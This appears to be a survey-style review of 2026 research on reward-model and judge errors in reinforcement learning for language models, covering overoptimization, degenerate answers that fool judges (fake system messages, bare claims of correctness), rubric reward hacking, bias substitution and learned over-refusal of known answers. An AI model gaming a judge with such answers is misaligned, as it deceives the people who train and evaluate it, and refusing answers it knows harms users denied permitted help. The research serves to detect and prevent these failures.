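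The researchers also had the methods label political statements for factual accuracy. Bootstrapping and nearly all the others produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

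The methods also did poorly on unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after being given almost only safe examples. None of the fully unsupervised methods ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Combining several methods, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only in some tests. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no trusted labels to check against.

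This makes sycophancy a particular concern for a reward model trained on its own labels. In their study of training stages, Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models already tend to side with the user's opinion. Labels that reward agreement could be highly coherent, and the policy would then learn to agree more.

### Moral judgements and other extensions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements about everyday behaviour, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Three of the four models did slightly better when fine-tuned on these labels than on human labels. On a second benchmark, ICM raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52%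 to 60% on utilitarian questions about which outcome is more pleasant.

ICM also reduced the error rate on statements about the rights of different social groups from about 12% to 4%. That result is harder to interpret because the test measures how consistently a model affirms each right, so a method that tends to give every claim the same label would also do well. The other results show that the models can recognize common moral opinions, which is useful for labelling, although common opinions can be wrong.

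Some newer methods try to stop the model from reinforcing its own errors. Rewarding a policy for agreeing with its own majority answer improves it at first, but *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that performance then collapses as wrong answers become the majority. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge on its own preferences but combines its current verdicts with an average of its earlier labels. This should dampen sudden changes, but it can't correct an error present from the start.

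*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model for images and text without using the model's own labels. It pairs an image's web caption with an altered version and treats the original as better. The people who design the alterations decide what the reward model learns to score highly, so the labels don't depend on which concept is most salient to the model. However, the original caption may be wrong, and the reward model can learn only about the kinds of flaw that the alterations introduce.

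## Which flaw in a judge a policy exploits first

All the label sources described so far leave errors in the reward, but a policy exploits only the errors it can find and reproduce. Several studies from 2026 examine which errors these are, and one predicts before training which flaw a policy will exploit first.

### The earlier picture: true quality peaks and falls

Earlier research studied how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model before the policy got worse, but did not examine the reward model's individual errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced what became the standard experiment. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true one. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained proxy reward models with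 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed these curves:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

With best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly that rate falls with further optimisation. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

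Larger reward models and more labels both improved true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The drift penalty only stopped training earlier. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers suspected this depended on their training settings.

If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with a higher proxy score still raises the true score on average. If the noise and the true score have equal variance, the true score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. The fall in the true score must therefore come from noise with a different distribution or from systematic errors in the proxy.

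Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the human and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true score grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The allowed divergence should also grow only with log M. In their theory, labels follow the true reward with at most random errors, so extra labels with systematic errors could be worth even less.

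Ensembles were an early remedy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the models score an answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0. The mean is 1.6, so one model's error still raises the combined score well above what the other four gave. The worst-case score is the lowest of the five, 0.9. The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.5, it is 0.88.

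With a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, ensembles improved the final true score of best-of-n by up to about 75%. True quality didn't decline with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scores, even at n = 12,500, but it did with the mean. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores only reduced the decline, and preventing it also required a small drift penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. However, five models trained on the same labels will probably all learn any systematic error in those labels, and then differences between their scores won't reveal it.

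### Exposure

A curve of true quality doesn't show which of the judge's errors caused the decline. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies this question with judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone punctuation mark, a bare claim to be correct, or a fake system message. The paper sorts known examples of these answers into 14 families.

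A degenerate answer can earn a reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. A flaw's exposure is the number of rewards it can be expected to earn in one training step:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that belong to the family, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts such an answer. Training used N = 256. If 2% of the starting policy's answers belong to a family and the judge accepts them on 60% of problems, the exposure is 3.1 rewards per step. For a family with p = 1% and a = 90%, it is 2.3. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second family as the greater danger, but the policy would collect rewards faster from the first.

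The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 300 steps. The judge's verdict was the only reward, while a rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. On its own, the policy produced only 19 degenerate answers in 174,760 samples, so the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with degenerate ones. Each family of degenerate answers made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. These shares rotated across three starting policies, so how often the policy initially produced a flaw didn't depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

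The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each trained three starting policies on hard problems and three on easy ones, for 24 runs. Three more judges trained policies only on hard problems, for another nine runs. The last three runs had no seeded flaws. A flaw counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

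The policy exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs, and the policy produced it most often in only 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

Six further runs tested more directly whether exposure, the product of the acceptance rate and the production rate, predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. Lyu and colleagues seeded only two flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of the two rates would predict different flaws. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. In one run, the judge accepted one flaw 61% of the time and the policy produced it at a rate of 2.1%, while the other flaw had a 90% acceptance rate and a 0.6% production rate. The policy first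 exploited the flaw with the lower acceptance rate.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation starts. In the main runs, the policy had earned a few hundred rewards from the first flaw before exploitation started, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. The researchers' fitted curve predicts a start at about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1 and step 120 for 2.3, but in the two-flaw runs exploitation started about a third earlier than predicted.

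A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted one kind of degenerate answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

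### Hard problems, later takeovers and patches

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. This follows largely from the way GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If the judge rewards a share q of a group of eight, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

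√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

A lone rewarded answer gets a weight of about 2.5, while each of six rewarded answers gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, a degenerate answer is often the only one the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly. In these runs, vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so each rewarded answer got about 2.6 times as much weight on the hard problems.

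Rejected attempts count too. If the judge accepts a flaw at rate a, its average advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If a judge accepts 60% of answers with a certain flaw, the average advantage of those answers (reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) is 1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but −0.1 when it accepts 65%. Training therefore discourages the flaw on easy problems, where the judge accepts ordinary answers more often than flawed ones.

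The same formula explains why a different flaw can take over later. Once answers with a 60% acceptance rate fill most of each group, q is also close to 60%, and their average advantage is close to zero. A flaw with a 90% acceptance rate then has an advantage of about 0.6 and can spread if the policy still produces it. In all six runs where a different flaw took over later, it had a higher acceptance rate than the first. In another run, the policy had already stopped producing the flaw with the higher acceptance rate, so the first one stayed in place. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, but acceptance rates matter more for which one it ends up exploiting.

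Fixing one flaw may not gain a developer much time. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of degenerate answer. In the two runs where the rule blocked the flaw the policy had originally exploited first, the policy exploited another flaw only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in three of the four runs, while acceptance rates predicted it in none. Lowering every flaw's exposure is a more useful target. Among the 21 seeded main runs on hard problems, the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 13 where the highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the other eight.

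The evidence comes from one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and flaws already known to researchers. In the three unseeded runs, the policy didn't exploit any flaw, and its exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every degenerate answer. The experiments therefore show which flaw a policy exploits first when several are within reach, but not how a flaw comes within reach in ordinary training. Larger policies might also find flaws outside the 14 families, and exposure doesn't cover errors that spread to new questions without the policy searching for them. Some newer judges accept these degenerate answers much less often. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one kind on 1.5% of problems and the others almost never, so the researchers didn't train a policy against it.

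### Three studies of rubric rewards

Open-ended tasks have no rule-based checker that can detect when a judge accepts a wrong answer. In rubric training, the reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that a judge marks as met. Three studies from 2026 each provide a separate reference score in a different way.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

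With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

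The better judge didn't solve every problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It's much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. However, the panel consists of language models and may share some errors with the training judges.

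Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known error to the reward so that they didn't need a stronger judge. One judge applied the rubric, and another checked for a feature chosen from a set of four. Answers with that feature received a bonus of 0.5, and the rubric score without the bonus could serve as the reference. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions) and HealthBench (health questions).

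The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The table shows when exploitation began and how the feature was related to good answers in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers with a good rubric score.

| Dataset and rewarded feature in Wang and colleagues | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
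| Instructions, a fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health, expressions of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training made it more common before the policy had learned to seek the bonus. Exposure doesn't capture this effect, since it measures only how often the starting policy produces a flaw. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

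The policy never exploited blessings on instructions or the fixed format on health questions. The researchers suspect that it produced these too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, which would fit the results on exposure. Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format on instructions spread slowly. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

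### Dropping random criteria

The third study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used one stronger judge and also tested a remedy. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with ordinary reward models.

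The remedy is to ignore a random share of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a question must be scored on the same remaining criteria, since GRPO compares them with one another. An easy trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on some steps, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

The table shows Sonnet's scores, in percent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

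| Questions and policy size in Yang and colleagues | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
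| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in almost every case, but it only slowed the decline and had little effect on the peak. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better score than continuing with either level of dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford a stronger judge to find the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues offer another way to decide when to stop. They measure how much less probability the policy assigns to its rubric-guided answers when the rubric is missing from the prompt. In their runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

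Dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical runs made the late score slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Near-duplicate criteria are another problem. If three criteria check the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement 50% of the time. When Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording, late scores rose by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most of their results come from a single run per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Dropout also can't penalize errors the rubric doesn't mention.

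### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often correct the reward for a known flaw. The most familiar example is length, which many methods penalise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO and similar methods. The correction did not prevent the decline from over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

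In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how a length penalty can replace one problem with another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model from the Skywork family, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

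Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, and each setting had four runs, so the penalty very probably caused the change. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and expressing uncertainty takes extra words, so a length penalty plausibly adds to the pressure on the policy to leave uncertainty out.

A small calculation shows how the bias can move. Suppose that length and confidence each vary with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy's answers, follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of −0.5. The reward adds 0.1 points per unit of each, and β is 0.1. Ideal training then shifts a feature's average by

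(its own reward weight + correlation × the other feature's reward weight) / β

Both averages rise by 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, average length falls by 0.5, but average confidence rises by 1.0. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length no longer lowers confidence. If the two features were uncorrelated, confidence would rise by 1.0 with or without the reward for length, so removing that reward would have no side effect.

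The outcome therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a test on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the bias with another or lowers true quality, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that another bias had replaced the original.

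The researchers also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general requests, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. On school mathematics problems, the correction reduced best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

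Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by using the new reward for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. The test should measure correctness and whichever of length, confidence or sycophancy the correction was meant to change. The same test would suit the sycophancy penalty that Gaebler and colleagues added to their constitutional reward. The test can only detect a move to features that the developer measures, so an unmeasured bias could still grow.

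## Which judge errors spread to new questions

Exposure predicts which wrongly accepted answers a policy will learn to produce. But a judge can also reject right answers, and a policy may repeat either mistake on questions it never saw in training. Across 814 training runs, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that policies hardly generalise from a judge's verdicts on individual answers, but generalise strongly when the verdicts depend on the kind of question.

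### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The policies were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each run used GRPO to train one policy on 750 short factual questions from one of three public datasets (PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open). The policy then answered about 750 new questions from memory. The reward was 1 if the grader accepted an answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the policy is more likely to be right than wrong.

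Yue and Vance compared several graders:

- the answer key;
- five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw only the question and the answer and gave a probability that the answer was correct;
- two better-informed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one of the small judges with the correct answer in its prompt;
- the policy's own majority answer from before training;
- artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

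A small judge would normally accept any answer to which it gives a probability above 0.5, but this is too lenient to teach abstention. On PopQA, the Qwen3.5-9B judge then accepted 87% of Llama's right answers and 49% of its wrong ones. If Llama has a chance c of being right, its expected reward for answering is roughly

0.87c + 0.49(1 − c) = 0.49 + 0.38c

This exceeds 0.5 as soon as c is above 3%, and Llama duly learned to answer almost everything.

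The researchers therefore raised the threshold. At the key-matched setting, the judge accepts as many of the untrained model's answers as the answer key does, and by the same calculation answering is the better choice when c is above 57%. At the strict setting, the judge accepts about 35% of answers. For Llama, it accepts 44% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Answering then earns less than 0.5 on average even when the policy is certain, so it is the better choice only on questions where the judge accepts answers more often than usual.

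Increasing the reward for "I don't know" was not a substitute for raising the threshold. With a reward of 0.85 and the default threshold, the Qwen policy still gave twice as many wrong answers as a policy trained with the answer key.

### Verdicts on single answers

When a policy trained with a judge gave wrong answers to training questions, that judge accepted them 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. One artificial grader was designed to accept a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary formula that no policy could predict. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

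The policies had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward, mainly when the same question came up again, so using each question only once should prevent much of this. A policy trained with a lenient judge still gives more wrong answers on new questions, because it never learns to abstain. On PopQA, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the lenient Qwen judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

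Correct verdicts on single answers generalise just as poorly. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which sampled 32 answers to each question and gave the most common one. The untrained version abstained on the questions where its samples agreed least, at the same rate as the trained policy. Yue and Vance scored both from 0 to 100 by true reward, which assigns the same points based on whether answers are actually right or wrong.

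Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above, but neither lead was statistically significant. Counting both the answers that training corrected and those it spoiled, training with the three knowledgeable graders produced a net gain of 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred questions over training on the policy's own majority answer.

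The likely reason is that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and no grader is there to check its answers to new questions. Training mostly taught the policies to answer correctly in one attempt the questions they could already get right by taking a vote over 32 samples.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found something similar with three other combinations of model and training data for each of three question sets. They compared models trained to abstain with untrained models, withholding the untrained models' least confident answers so that both answered equally often. With a good measure of confidence, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% of the answers the trained models declined to give. But the trained models gained about five correct answers per hundred questions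 answered, so training may pass on more knowledge in some set-ups than Yue and Vance found.

An error spreads further to new questions if the policy can detect a pattern in it. The table shows how much of each error's effect on training questions also appeared on new ones.

| Error in Yue and Vance | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary formula | 1% |
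| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejecting right answers, with a strict judge | 17–27% |
| Accepting long answers even when wrong | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

### Capitals of former states

Yue and Vance noticed that the judges often rejected right answers about the capitals of former states. They wrote new questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

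Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but for only 1% of the present-day ones. Before training, it named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples, but after training it declined to answer in all six runs.

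The judge had not rated such answers wrong. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict setting required more than 0.98.

| Grader for Llama on PopQA | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
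| Qwen judge, default | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, strict | 0.4% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Llama's own majority answer | 7% | 20% | 82.9 | 11% |

The key-matched setting gives a third as many wrong answers as the default for nearly the same reward, but Llama already refused to answer 42% of the questions about capitals of former states at that setting. The refusal rate ranged from 10% to 68% across five runs.

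A policy can also become more extreme than its judge. At the strict setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while the policy trained with that judge refused 89% and 5%. The reward explains much of this. If a policy can't predict which answers within a category the judge will accept, it earns the most reward by refusing the whole category when the judge accepts less than half of the answers, and by answering all of it when the judge accepts more.

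### Changing only twelve verdicts

To test whether the twelve training answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's key-matched rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on those twelve. Llama refused questions about 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve answers (range 0% to 13% across three runs), and 90% when the grader rejected them all (79% to 100% across three runs).

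When the grader copied another judge's strict rejections, a few verdicts were enough to make Llama refuse most questions about capitals. Llama refused 31% of them when the grader rejected none of its twelve correct answers about former states, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. The jump at four may have occurred because Llama had already got the other five former-state questions wrong. With four correct answers rejected as well, only about 8 of its 17 answers earned a reward, just under the half needed for answering to earn more reward than refusing.

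The researchers also checked whether strictness alone could explain the loss. They added random rejections to the answer key until policies trained on it abstained about as often as those trained by the judges. At the strict setting, the random rejections removed 50% of the former-state capitals for Llama and 19% for Qwen, whereas the four judges they tested removed 89% to 98% for Llama and 53% to 82% for Qwen. For Llama, strictness therefore accounts for a large part of the loss at this setting. At the key-matched setting it accounts for little, since random rejections removed 4% to 5%, against 42% for the Qwen judge and 38% for the Mistral judge.

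Random errors are more harmful here than in ordinary comparisons because abstaining always earns 0.5. If a grader randomly rejects 60% of right answers, answering can earn at most 0.4 on average, so the highest-scoring policy is to abstain on every question. Even an answer key can cause this. The NQ-open key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, often because they were worded differently from the key's answers, and four of the six Qwen runs trained with it ended up saying "I don't know" to every question.

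The policies could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When the researchers prevented them from producing "I don't know", the policies trained with the four strict judges correctly named 95% of these capitals for Llama and 90% for Qwen. But the four Qwen runs that refused every question on NQ-open had lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they got only 4% right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

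False rejections can do much less harm when the policy can avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected right answers containing a common formatting symbol. The policies stopped using the symbol and eventually performed about as well as with a correct checker. A policy can't avoid rejections that depend on the question in this way, because it doesn't choose which questions it receives. False acceptances did more damage in this study. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python", the policies began to write made-up program output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

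### Why overall scores hide the loss

Only 11 of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, so refusing all 11 would lower its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. In the key-matched test of the twelve verdicts, the policies that lost the category abstained on 6% of test questions, and those that kept it abstained on 8%. The policies that lost the category also had a reward 2.6 points lower, but a developer couldn't tell from this that a category is missing.

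Strict judges can also change which known answers a policy withholds, with little effect on how many. Across the three datasets, policies trained with these judges withheld 25.5 answers that they had known per 100 new questions. Policies trained with random rejections withheld 26.6 when they abstained equally often.

The judges also often rejected right answers to questions such as "In what country is X?". On new PopQA questions, Llama policies trained by strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and consistently. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

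Yue and Vance recommend checking for such gaps before training. A developer can collect answers on which nearly all the untrained model's samples agree, then count how many the judge rejects for each question type. For Llama, this count predicted fairly well which types the strict judges' policies would refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.14 at the key-matched setting, so developers should also compare refusals by question type after training.

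### Juries with the same errors

A majority vote among judges did not remove the problem, because the judges often rejected the same right answers. When one strict judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A jury of all five small judges, made equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. Qwen policies trained with this jury refused to answer for 85% of the known former-state capitals, and Llama policies for 95%.

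Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how little independent information such panels contain. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a reading task, so they were worth about 2.2 judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that another panel of ten judges is worth about 3.5, and that differences in model family or prompt do not explain the shared errors.

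Giving judges outside information seems to help more than adding votes. Zhou and Lin (*JuryProbe*, 2026) gave three small judges factual claims in which they had changed a number or a name. All three judges accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent, about 3 times as often for numbers and 18 times as often for names. With a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. Similarly, when Yue and Vance's judge had access to the correct answer and used its default threshold, the policies it trained kept all the capitals.

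A less strict jury might still be useful. The five-judge jury distinguished right from wrong answers better than any of its members, so it could accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. At one such setting, it rejected two to four of the twelve training answers, while single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with this jury.

### Using the model's own majority answer

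Training on the policy's own majority answer requires no judge. Like Internal Coherence Maximization, it relies on the model's consistency, but it uses a simple vote instead of a search. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

Across the six combinations of policy and dataset, average true reward was 0.2 points lower than with the answer key (95% interval: 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher). The Qwen policies refused to answer 9% of questions about known former-state capitals, and the Llama policies refused 11%. Better-informed graders still led to higher reward than the majority answer did, by 2.0 points for Sonnet and 3.1 for the judge that saw the correct answers.

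*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why a wrong majority answer often does little harm. GRPO adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies them to the same network. If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful signal the questions share eventually grows in proportion to that number. With four times as many questions, the combined error roughly doubles but the signal quadruples.

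Wilson and colleagues tested this by altering correct labels for mathematical answers and comparing the resulting training updates with the update from the correct labels. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. When they flipped about 20% of labels at random, the estimated cosine with the correct update stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on length, it fell to 0.29. When the length rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones. The length-rule result would also explain why a judge's consistent rejections of one kind of answer spread so easily.

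Similar updates can still produce different results. In the paper's longer comparison, training on majority answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on a mathematics test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

Labeling by majority vote also fails when the model favors a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra samples make the majority more stable but can't correct it. If a model chooses the right one of two answers 40% of the time, a vote among 15 samples will be wrong 79% of the time, and a vote among 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time.

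Overconfidence caused the one clear failure in Yue and Vance's experiments. When 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 samples agreed on a TriviaQA answer, that answer was right only 47% of the time. The policy learned to answer too often and finished 3.4 points below the policy trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples eliminated the difference, but choosing that number requires labelled questions. With 100 labels, estimates of the number of matching samples at which Qwen's answers become more often right than wrong ranged from 15 to 31, so a developer may need more labels.

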